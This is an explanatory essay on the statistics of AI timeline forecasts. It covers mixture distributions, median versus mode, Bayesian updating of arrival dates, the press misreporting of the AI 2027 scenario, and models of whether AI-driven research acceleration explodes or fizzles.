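People who quote a forecast usually want a single year. When a forecast has one narrow, symmetrical peak, the most likely year, the median and the mean nearly coincide, and it hardly matters which of them they get. In the example from the last section, with 60% on the baseline, 35% on disruption and 5% on never, the three are far apart. The next table keeps 5% on never and moves weight between the other two branches, with all times in years from now:

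| Weight on baseline | Most likely time | Median | Mean if AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 60% | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 50% | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| 40% | 4 | 21 | 21 |
| 30% | 4 | 25 | 24 |

### The median

The median doesn't depend on how late AI arrives in the slowest scenarios, so a forecaster who uses it doesn't have to decide whether a very long delay means 80 years or 800.

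In a mixture, however, the median can be very sensitive to the weights. Lowering the baseline's weight from 80% to 60% moves the median by about two years, and lowering it from 60% to 40% moves the median by thirteen. At a weight of 60%, the baseline alone supplies the first 50% of the probability once about five sixths of its arrivals have happened. At 50%, it would do so only after all of its arrivals, so the median comes only with the first few arrivals from the disruption branch. At 40%, the disruption branch has to supply ten percentage points, which takes until year 21.

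A short derivation gives the size of the effect. Let m be the median and w the baseline's weight. Then

w·F1(m) + (0.95 − w)·F2(m) = 0.5.

If a small amount of weight, δ, moves from the baseline to disruption, the total at the old median falls by δ × [F1(m) − F2(m)]. The median has to move later to make up the loss, and each extra year adds f(m), the density at that point. So

shift in the median ≈ δ × [F1(m) − F2(m)] / f(m).

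| Weight on baseline | F1(m) − F2(m) | Density at the median | Shift per percentage point of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.83 | 3.7 points a year | 0.2 years |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.9 points a year | 1.1 years |
| 40% | 0.81 | 1.8 points a year | 0.5 years |

The gap between the branches is large in all three rows, so the differences between rows come mostly from the density. At a weight of 50%, the median is in the trough, where each year adds so little probability that the median has to move a long way to recover one lost percentage point. The formula is accurate only for small changes in weight. Starting from 60%, it predicts that a ten-point change in weight shifts the median by about two years, but the true shift is more than five years because the density falls as the median moves into the trough.

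The median can depend heavily on the weight given to disruption, which is usually the number the forecaster knows least about. Two people could agree on everything about AI research, differ by ten percentage points on the chance of a war or a treaty, and report medians of 8 and 14 years. If they disagreed only about AI research, one of them would need a baseline median of almost 9 years instead of 5 to produce the same difference.

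The effect is weaker when the disruption branch is wide. If its log standard deviation is 0.8 instead of 0.4, the medians at baseline weights of 60%, 50% and 40% are 8, 10 and 15 years. Whether the weight goes to the disruption branch or the never branch also makes little difference at first, since neither adds much probability in the first fifteen years. Moving ten percentage points from the baseline to the never branch also produces a median of 14 years. But once the never branch has more than half the weight, there is no median date. The participant in the 2020 forecasting thread who gave it 52% therefore had no median year.

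Even when everyone accepts the median, it leaves out most of what a planner would want to know. The example has a median of 8 years and gives a 35% chance that AGI takes more than 20 years, while a single lognormal branch with the same median and the baseline's log standard deviation gives a 4% chance.

### The mean

The never branch makes the mean infinite. A forecaster can avoid this by replacing "never" with some distant date, but the mean then depends heavily on the date chosen. Placing the 5% at 500 years gives the whole forecast a mean of 40 years, while placing it at 5,000 years gives a mean of 265 years, although the choice makes no difference to any decision this century. A simulation that stops at a fixed year and counts every unfinished run as arriving then can have the same problem, because its mean depends on the stopping year.

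Without the never branch, the mean is about 16 years, near the bottom of the trough. AGI has about a 3% chance of arriving within two years of that date, compared with 36% for a four-year period around the first peak. The mean falls there because it averages one cluster of arrivals around year 5 with another around year 30, and there is very little probability in between.

The mean is better than the median in one way, because it responds evenly to the weights. It moves later by a little under three years for every ten percentage points of weight added to the disruption scenario. Someone whose costs rise in proportion to the wait, such as a funder paying a fixed amount each year until AGI arrives, might reasonably use the mean for budgeting, but not to predict when AGI will arrive.

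### The most likely year

The mode has the opposite fault to the median, since it hardly responds to the weights. In the example, it stays just under 4 years until the baseline's weight falls to about 16%, then jumps to about 25 years. A forecaster could raise the weight on disruption from 20% to 60% without changing the most likely year. The mode depends only on the highest peak, so it leaves out everything else, including the entire never branch.

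The most likely year is also usually too early to be a sensible guess at when AGI will arrive. With the original weights, there is about an 81% chance that AGI arrives after that year or never.

Unlike the median, the mode also depends on whether time is measured in calendar years or on a log scale. If the baseline's weight is 50%, the mode is still just under 4 years in calendar time but 30 years in log time, because the disruption branch has the higher peak on the log scale.

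Kokotajlo's early 2026 curve for TED-AI has the same problem, though it has only one peak. Its most likely arrival year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The most likely US presidential term for arrival is the next one, at 35%, even though 2028 falls in the current term, which ends in January 2029 and has a 28% chance.

The curve also seems to conflict with the AI Futures Project post of 30 December 2025, in which Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would be no AGI even in 2050. The curve's 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, which leaves at least a 10% chance that TED-AI has not arrived by 2050. The two figures may not concern the same milestone, because the post defines TED-AI precisely but uses "AGI" loosely for a group of milestones, some of which could come earlier. Kokotajlo could also have changed his mind in the weeks between the two forecasts.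 Either way, the 6% ceiling on lasting disruption that follows from the December post doesn't apply to the TED-AI curve, which allows a higher probability.

### Median inputs and median outputs

Modellers often run a simulation once with every input at its median, because this gives a single trajectory that is easy to plot and explain. Readers can easily mistake the resulting date for the median of the forecast. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the two dates separately and warns that they sometimes differ significantly.

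Suppose a project has three stages, and each independently takes one year with 60% probability and ten years with 40%. The median for each stage is one year, so a run with median inputs finishes in three years. But all three stages take one year only 22% of the time, and the median of the simulated totals is twelve years.

Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps model adds up stages in a similar way. Each of Lifland's seven gaps could take far longer than its median. For example, he gave the need to work without outside feedback a median of 6 months and a 90th percentile of 45 months. His seven medians add up to 42.5 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The median of the total is longer, because the gaps are unlikely to all be at or below their medians. The model assumes the gaps are correlated, so a world with one long gap tends to have others. This keeps the median of the total closer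 to 42.5 months than it would be if the gaps were independent.

Some inputs have no median. In the time-horizon model, progress can be exponential or superexponential, with no halfway point between the two. With the other inputs at their medians, the model reaches a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth is superexponential and in September 2028 if it is exponential, according to the AI Futures Project. The simulations published in April 2025 drew a growth pattern at random for each run, and their median was August 2027. War and peace would have no halfway point either in a model that included both. A modeller has to choose one of the two options for the run with median inputs, and if peace has more than half the weight, that run will probably leave out disruption.

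### Conditional medians

A forecast can have several correct medians, depending on what the forecaster assumes. In the example, the median is 5 years if no disruption occurs, 7.5 years if AGI arrives at all, and 8 years across all branches. If the baseline has a weight of 50%, those medians become 5, 11 and 14 years. Someone who then quotes the no-disruption median as the overall median understates it by nine years.

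The largest recent survey figure of this kind comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. It then asked for the year in which this would happen, assuming it does. To count as AGI, a system must beat 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work within a cost limit and be commercially available.

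The median expert gave the event an 80% probability. Assuming it happens, experts gave 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 to remove that assumption gives 20%, 40% and 60% for the same years. The panel therefore thinks there is about a 40% chance that AGI will have arrived and been recognized by 2050, the widely quoted date.

If the event has an 80% chance of happening, its unconditional median is the date at which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Linear interpolation between the conditional 50% date (2050) and 75% date (2065) puts the median in 2057 or 2058. More generally, the unconditional median of an event with probability p is at the 0.5/p point of the conditional distribution. If p is 60%, that is the 83rd percentile. If p is below 50%, the median falls after 2100 or doesn't exist, however early the conditional dates are.

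The remaining 20% includes AGI that arrives after 2100 and AGI that arrives sooner but leaves the panel divided over whether it meets the definition, so it is not the probability that AGI never arrives. The dates likewise describe when panellists will agree that a system meets the definition, which could be some time after the first one does.

The conversion is also only approximate, because 80% and 2050 are medians across the panel and may not come from the same person. Suppose a panel has three members, who give AGI a 95%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, they give it an 80%, 20% and 50% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the members' unconditional chances of AGI by 2050 are 76%, 16% and 15%, with a median of 16%. The error disappears if the members who think AGI is more likely also expect it sooner,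 because the same member then gives the median answer to both questions. That pattern seems more natural, so 40% is probably not far off, but we would need the individual answers to confirm it.

### How newspapers misreported *AI 2027*

The best-documented case of these confusions concerns the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when he began the first draft in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because he found the benchmarks-and-gaps argument persuasive. The scenario was nearly finished by then, and the team decided against setting it a year later because the change would take a lot of work without altering the implications. In episode 50 of the AI risk podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said that everyone on the team saw 2027 as the most likely year or close to it, though his own median for AGI at publication was 2031.

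The year in the title was therefore roughly a mode. Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast gave medians from the start, and in May 2025 Lifland added a table to its appendix with the most likely years beside them:

| Lifland's forecast for a superhuman coder | Most likely year | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model, April 2025 | 2026 | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
| Time-horizon model, May 2025 | 2027 | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 |
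| Benchmarks-and-gaps model, April 2025 | 2027 | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model, May 2025 | 2027 or 2028 | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 |

In every row, the median is one to three years after the most likely year, and the interval extends at least a decade past the median. Few readers of the scenario would have seen an appendix to one of its supplements. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to the front page of *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

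A month later the AI Futures Project released its new model, and in January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. The Guardian's article, which also ran in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, compared the original scenario's date for autonomous coding, 2027, with a new forecast of the early 2030s, and gave 2034 for superintelligence. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called 2027 a "central estimate", although Kokotajlo's median had been later than that and Lifland's had been 2031.

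The AI Futures Project published its correction the same month. It objected that several of the articles had implied confidence in 2027, which the team never had, and that journalists had compared the most likely year from an old forecast with the new model's output at median inputs. Those two numbers would have differed even if nobody had changed their mind. The articles also presented the results as Kokotajlo's view, but the inputs were Lifland's, which the model's website showed by default. The team has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default.

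Comparing the scenario's 2027 with December 2031, the date the new model gives for a superhuman coder with median inputs, suggests a delay of four to five years. Comparing medians with medians gives a smaller change. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, about three and a half years.

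The newspapers had some excuse. The team admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new modes prominently, so journalists would have had to search for a fair comparison. The AI Futures Project's December announcement had also described a shift of roughly three to five years in the median for full coding automation. That shift was in the model's output, and most of it came from better modelling of how AI speeds up research. Lifland's adjusted median moved by only about two years (though for a slightly easier milestone), because he had never fully trusted the earlier model.

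The charge that the newspapers implied confidence is also too harsh on the Guardian's text. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian retelling, the article called 2027 a "most likely" guess and mentioned that some of the team expected a later date. It also quoted Kokotajlo as writing that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario came out. A reader who noticed that quotation could have realized that the comparison was unsound, but the headline was about a delay. In the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team reported that it had written to every publication and that only one had replied, which denied any error in its article.

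The news of a delay soon went out of date, because by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved about a year and a half earlier, according to the AI Futures Project. In November, Defense One reported in the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as next year. "As soon as" is another kind of summary, which gives the early edge of a distribution without its probability. In the invented example, a journalist could write that AGI may arrive in as little as two and a half years, and the forecaster would agree while giving AGI a 5% chance of arriving that soon.

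### The case for naming the most likely year

In his AXRP interview, Lifland accepted that a detailed scenario is less likely to come true than a vague one, but thought the detail worth having because it gives people specific hypotheses to examine. Such a scenario has to be set in a particular year, and the most likely year is arguably a better choice than the median. In the invented example, the median of 8 years is later than 83% of the baseline's arrivals and earlier than nearly all of those that follow a disruption. A scenario set in that year would have to describe either unusually slow progress or an almost impossibly fast recovery, whereas one set in year 4, the most likely year, would describe an ordinary baseline future.

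The same thing happens with ordinary plans. Someone who adds up the time for each step of a job may get four months, yet expect the job to take six because something usually goes wrong. She can't add the extra two months to any one step, since each mishap is unlikely. The list of steps is still more useful than the six-month estimate to a colleague who wants to check her reasoning.

The need for time to prepare is another reason to name an early year. A government that would need two years to respond to TED-AI can't ignore a 27% chance that it will arrive by 2028 just because later dates are more likely in total.

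One of the scenario's authors has proposed that the chosen year should lie between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles, and that the writers should be open about which summary they are using. Kokotajlo's 2028 passes, at the 27th percentile. The invented example passes with a baseline weight of 60%, which puts the mode at the 19th percentile, but fails with a weight below about 49%. The test seems sensible because it rules out the mode in exactly those mixtures where most of the probability lies elsewhere.

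The most likely year is a poor summary for readers who treat it as a deadline. If 2027 ends without AGI, many people will conclude that the forecasters were wrong, even though each of them thought a later date more likely than not. Those who had been warning about AI might then lose credibility just as the median approached. Saying which summary a forecast uses is supposed to prevent this. AI 2027 did give Kokotajlo's later median in a footnote on the day of publication, but it put the most likely year in its title.

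## How the forecast changes as years pass without AGI

In the invented example, a forecaster who predicts AGI in about 8 years is right to predict, after five years without it, that it will take about 15 more. The revision seems like an excuse, but those five years rule out every future in which AGI would already have arrived, and nearly all of those futures belonged to the baseline.

### Updating the weights

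Under Bayes' rule, a branch's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability, within that branch, that AGI has not arrived yet. Writing S1(t) for 1 − F1(t),

new weight of branch 1 = w1·S1(t) / (w1·S1(t) + w2·S2(t) + ...).

The baseline branch has a median of five years, so if five years pass without AGI, its weight falls from 0.60 to 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. The disruption branch had almost no chance of AGI in that time, so its weight stays at about 0.35, and the never branch stays at 0.05. Dividing each by their total of 0.70 gives new weights of 43% for the baseline, 50% for disruption and 7% for never.

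| Years without AGI | Baseline | Disruption | Never | Median wait from then | Median, in years from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 8 years | 8 |
| 5 | 43% | 50% | 7% | 15 years | 20 |
| 10 | 11% | 78% | 11% | 20 years | 30 |
| 15 | 2% | 85% | 13% | 18 years | 33 |
| 20 | Under 1% | 85% | 14% | 15 years | 35 |

The dates within each branch change too. After five years without AGI, the baseline branch's median has moved from year 5 to year 7. But most of the twelve-year jump in the overall median happens because it crosses the trough between the peaks, where small changes in the weights move it a lot. The first three years without AGI move the overall median only from year 8 to about year 10, and the next two move it to year 20. Once the disruption branch has most of the weight, the expected wait for AGI starts to shrink again, because that branch's peak is getting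 closer.

The forecast also becomes less precise. Its 80% interval is 43 years wide at the start and 51 years wide after five years. After ten years it has no upper end, because the never branch has more than 10% of the probability. Lifland thinks the same could happen to his own forecasts. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, a reader asked whether another year of data would reduce his uncertainty about the Automated Coder. Lifland thought that on average it should, but that evidence for later dates might make him less confident, partly because the expected slowdown in compute and hiring would spread the remaining progress over more years.

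### When a later date is a fair revision

In the example, AGI initially has a 30% chance of arriving within 5 years and a 65% chance within 20. If the first five years pass without it, the chance by year 20 falls to (65 − 30) / 70 = 50%. The forecaster knows in advance that her 65% has a 30% chance of rising to 100% and a 70% chance of falling to 50%. These average to 65%, so she has no reason to lower her forecast before the years pass. But she will only have to publish a revision if AGI has not arrived, and if elapsed time is the only news, she can only revise towards later dates. A forecaster who keeps moving her date back is therefore not necessarily acting in bad faith or correcting a mistake.

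The same calculation works on real forecasts. If the period to which a forecast assigned probability p passes without the milestone arriving, the new median is the old forecast's (50% + p/2) point. The Astral Codex Ten forecast has 25%, 50% and 75% dates of 2027, 2034 and 2045. If 2027 passes without AGI, the median should move to the old 62.5% point, which is around 2039 by linear interpolation. If 2034 also passes, the median should be 2045. If the author later announces those dates, he will be following his original forecast.

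This defence can excuse any missed date if the forecaster did not publish her weights beforehand. Suppose a colleague privately gave 95% to the same baseline, 4% to disruption and 1% to never. After ten years without AGI, she should expect to wait between four and five more years, but she could announce 20 and claim that she had always taken disruption seriously. If she had published her weights, readers could catch this. They could also compare the two original forecasts. The first gave a 45% chance to ten years without AGI and the colleague's gave 13%, so the outcome favours the first by about 3.5 to 1.

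### Evidence other than elapsed time

So far the forecaster has acted as if she knew only that AGI had not arrived. In reality she would also know whether a war had started or a government had halted AI development, and this can matter more than the date. Suppose that half of the futures in both the disruption and never branches would show a serious disruption within five years. If five years pass without AGI and without a disruption, each of the three branches loses half of its probability. The weights return to 60%, 35% and 5%, and the median wait is 5 years instead of 15. If a serious disruption has begun, the baseline drops out altogether and the median wait is about 27 years. (Both figures leave the dates within the disruption branch unchanged, which is a simplification, since a disruption that starts later would probably end later.)

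Other evidence should mostly change the AGI arrival dates within the baseline. If the supply of chips grows more slowly than expected, those dates move later, but war is no more likely. If AI systems improve faster than expected, the dates move earlier. A forecaster who responds to slow chip growth by raising the weight on disruption will get a later median, but for the wrong reason, and she will be slow to correct it if chip production recovers.

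In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to simulations. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They kept only the runs of their model that matched this figure, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the dates moved somewhat later, because the rise from 1.2 to 1.7 was slower than in most of the runs they had kept.

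Filtering works well if the model is roughly right, but this observation was also evidence against the model. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. The surviving runs were therefore unusual, and the team looked for errors in the model without reaching a firm conclusion. The team's simpler extrapolations mostly pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the filtered runs are not the only evidence for early dates. But most of these extrapolations depend on recent measurements of the speedup, and METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

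### How two forecasters revised their dates

The AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI. Adding their 2026 updates gives this record:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 (Kokotajlo), 2021 (Lifland) | About 2050 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
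| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The earliest entries are rough. Kokotajlo's first two medians are reconstructed from the probability he gave to 2040. His shift from 2050 to 2030 during 2020 also involved a different event, a "point of no return" that need not coincide with AGI.

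Elapsed time cannot explain the changes up to 2024, because it can only move a median later. Lifland said in 2022 that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. He later moved his median from 2038 to 2035, which he attributed at least partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. Other people's opinions are weaker evidence than a benchmark result, especially if those people had been influencing each other. In December 2024 he moved his median to 2032 after seeing early results from the *AI 2027* timelines model and higher scores than he expected on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills.

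Both medians moved later in 2025, and the passage of time explains only a small part of the change. Lifland had probably given AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving by January 2026. The passing months alone would therefore have moved his median at most to the date by which he had previously given AGI a 55% chance of arriving, perhaps a year after his old median. His median moved by about three and a half years. His stated reasons were corrections to the timelines model, evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and then early results from the replacement model.

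In April 2026 the forecast moved back towards earlier dates because of both new measurements and a change of judgement. After METR revised its task suite and tested new models, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, according to the AI Futures Project. If ten doublings remained, that change would shorten the wait by 15 months. He also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the new rate. The second change is harder for an outsider to check, since nobody has measured how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs.

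Some forecasters who revise their dates identify the prediction that failed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains a shift towards earlier dates this way. Its author had expected the time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seemed to be about 20 times as long. Other revisions involve no new evidence. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's April update, another forecaster first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After examining his numbers more carefully, he decided that he was close to Lifland on the Automated Coder and TED-AI, and said that his views were not very stable. Small changes in a published median may therefore mean very little.

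Revisions in both directions are a good sign, since a forecaster who can predict the direction of her next revision should make it now. But before mid-2025, Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031, which suggests that he was reacting too little each time, though five moves are a small sample. *Quickly, There's No Time* similarly argues that many people should have made their November revisions months before, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace of development. It also raises the concern that some forecasters are now overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

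### What can be tested before AGI arrives

A reader of the December model said he trusted the team somewhat less after it moved the date from 2027 to 2031, and asked whether anyone could test the forecast before 2031 or the arrival of an Automated Coder. He wanted smaller milestones with each forecaster's name attached. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes a similar point about Anthropic's prediction, which it considers unlikely to come true. It gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but says it would have been better if the prediction had been more precise and had included intermediate steps.

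According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo updates his forecast by comparing the pace of real events with that of the *AI 2027* scenario and stretching the scenario's remaining dates to match. The scenario reaches an Automated Coder about 21 months after publication. At 75% of its pace, that takes 28 months, which gives mid-2027. The result depends heavily on which predictions are used to measure the pace. After the team's earlier estimate of 65%, the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the speedup of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that the overall figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The team replied that AI company revenue had since overtaken the scenario's. Choosing the measures and their weights beforehand would prevent much of this argument.

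In a pilot forecasting study, METR (2025) used a more demanding milestone: whether AI would make as much progress every four months as it had made per year between 2018 and 2024, for some two-year period before 2029. METR measured progress between two models by how much more computing power developers would have needed to match the later model with the algorithms they had when they built the earlier one, given about three months to adapt them. This milestone tests whether AI research is accelerating, years before most forecasters expect AGI. But nobody can observe that amount of computing power directly, so a close result could be hard to settle.

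Capability milestones provide little evidence about how likely a disruption is. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance to a serious disruption before AGI and another gives zero. If AGI arrives without one, the first will have given that outcome 90% and the second 100%, so someone who had found them equally credible would favour the second by only 53 to 47. A disruption would refute the second forecaster, but it would not show that 10% was right, since a third forecaster who had said 40% would be favoured over the first by four to one. If the true risk were 10%, it would take about 145 independent histories on average to favour that figure over 5% by 20 to 1.

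Forecasters can get more evidence by answering many short-range questions, such as whether China will blockade Taiwan this year, whether shipments of AI chips will fall by a fifth, or whether a leading company will stop training for a month. The Brier score charges a forecaster who gave probability p a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. If the true chance is q, the expected penalty is

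q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when p equals q. A scoring rule is called proper if, like this one, it gives forecasters their best average score when they report what they believe. For rare events, a logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more harshly. If someone says 0% and the event happens, the logarithmic penalty is infinite, while the Brier penalty is 1.

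If such events each have a 5% chance and a forecaster keeps saying 20%, about 32 independent questions would on average be enough to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. She would need more in practice, because one war over Taiwan could settle several of the questions at once. Short-range questions also test only how often disruptions begin. Until a blockade or a treaty happens, forecasters have to use their judgement to estimate how long it would delay AGI.

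## Takeoff forecasts that split into explosion and fizzle

AI that can do AI research may speed up its own development, but each improvement takes more research than the last as the easy ideas run out. If the extra speed outweighs the extra difficulty, AI could go from automating coding to superintelligence within months. Otherwise, progress slows and the same advance could take decades. A takeoff forecast can therefore contain two very different groups of outcomes even without separate scenarios such as a war or a pause.

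### The doubling ratio

Suppose that AI doubles the speed of AI research several times over, and that each doubling takes b times as long as the one before. If each doubling needs q times as much research as the last, and that research now goes twice as fast, then b = q/2. Progress accelerates if q is below 2 and slows down if it is above 2. The time for n doublings, as a multiple of the time for the first, is

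(1 − b^n) / (1 − b),

or simply n if b is exactly 1. Ten doublings take about 3.2 times as long as the first one when b is 0.7, and about 26 times as long when b is 1.2. With a first doubling of four months, the totals are:

| b | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 0.9 | 2.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 1.0 | 3.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 1.1 | 5.3 years | 19 years |
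| 1.2 | 8.7 years | 62 years |

Outcomes change gradually as b passes 1. They separate because small differences in b compound, so the split is much wider after twenty doublings than after ten.

A smooth distribution for b is enough to produce both groups. If b is lognormal with a median of 1.2 and a log standard deviation of 0.6, ten doublings take less than three years in about 37% of cases and more than thirty years in another 37% or so, with only 26% in between. The distribution of times still has a single peak because the slow cases are spread over a long tail, with 28% of all cases taking more than a century. "Explosion" and "fizzle" are therefore convenient names for the two ends of one distribution, which need not have the two peaks of a mixture with widely separated branches.

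The fast end of the table assumes that doublings can keep getting shorter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this is harder than recent economic models suggest, because of the generation time, which is how long it takes for better AI to improve research and for that research to produce better AI. Capabilities can head towards infinity at a finite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential without heading towards infinity at any finite date. If no doubling could take less than a month, the path with b = 0.7 would need 16 months for ten doublings and 26 months for twenty, instead of about 13 for either.

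### The two AI Futures models

The takeoff model behind *AI 2027* produced a very wide split. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute stops growing. They estimated how long human researchers would need to reach each later milestone without AI's help, and then how much AI would speed them up. Their simulation raises the speedup gradually between milestones.

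| Next milestone | Time needed by humans alone (80% interval) | Speedup at the start | Projected arrival (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 times | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 times | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 times | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

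The forecasters define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task, and they expect it to speed up research 2,000 times. Research that would take humans a million years would still take 500 years, so although their median takeoff lasts about a year, their 80% interval runs from three months to more than seven decades.

Kokotajlo and Lifland began their estimate for the first step with an explicit mixture. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, 25% that it would need new training environments but no extra compute, 30% that those environments would need much more compute, and 30% that the obstacle would be scientific. They then replaced the last three cases with a single lognormal, so a reader who thinks the scientific obstacle is more likely has no separate weight to change in the final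 distribution.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model approaches b differently, concentrating on research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. The project calculated how long successive doublings of research speed would take if only taste improved, with compute and coding ability held fixed. In the older model, each doubling took roughly 0.7 times as long as the last. With Lifland's median parameters in the new model, each takes 20% longer than the last. Doublings get faster in 38% of his simulations, and in 17% of all his simulations they speed up at least as much as in the older model.

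The median simulation is fairly close to the threshold. Lifland's parameters imply that each doubling needs about 2.4 times as much research as the last, and the pace would stay constant if it needed 2 times as much. If AI's research taste improved about 27% faster than he assumed for a given amount of progress, the median simulation would no longer slow down. Nobody has measured research taste directly. The project estimated its rate of improvement from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures, so an error of that size is quite possible.

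The new model is also less "binary", in the project's word, because it gives lower probabilities to very fast and very slow takeoffs. The project attributes this mainly to compute growth, though it describes its investigation as shallow. Compute growth clearly can eliminate very slow takeoffs. In the lognormal example, nearly half of the runs took more than ten years. If extra compute kept every doubling to a year or less, no run would take longer than 9.3 years, and the fast runs would hardly change. The probability of a very fast takeoff is lower for a different reason, the less optimistic estimate of how quickly research taste improves.

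Lifland's model gives a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year and 43% within three. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his all-things-considered forecast. This nearly doubles the chance of a takeoff lasting between one and three years, from 17% to 30%, which puts even more probability in the middle of the distribution. He made the change mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These effects take longer to matter than better software, but they could keep a takeoff going when software alone would not. He also thought that companies with vast amounts of AI labour would choose research that needs less compute.

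The model also gives a 38% chance that the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence is at least as quick as the older model's median. This is different from the share of simulations in which doublings get faster, because some runs could be that quick with help from extra compute or better coding even if improvements in taste alone would slow down.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) study the same threshold in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*. According to the AI Futures Project, they rely mostly on trends in how efficiently AI reaches a given level of performance, then adjust upwards because better algorithms also make new capabilities possible with the same compute. They express the gains as an equivalent increase in the number of parallel researchers. The AI Futures Project considers research taste a more natural unit, since it expects better judgement about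 experiments to drive any explosion. Efficiency trends are easier to observe, though, so a forecaster could reasonably give weight to both methods.

David Roodman's 2020 growth model, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, extrapolates world economic output. Growth in the model is partly random, so some simulated paths explode and others don't. This kind of split would remain even if we knew the model's parameters exactly. The split in Lifland's simulations comes from uncertainty about the parameters, so better measurements could in principle remove much of it.

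### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate which side of the threshold AI is on now. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1.

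Growth slows and eventually fizzles out if the product of three quantities is below 1: the return to research, the response of capability to better algorithms, and the response of research effort to capability. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Historical data suggest that the return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5, so each extra point on the index requires algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient. Each point must therefore increase research effort by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself.

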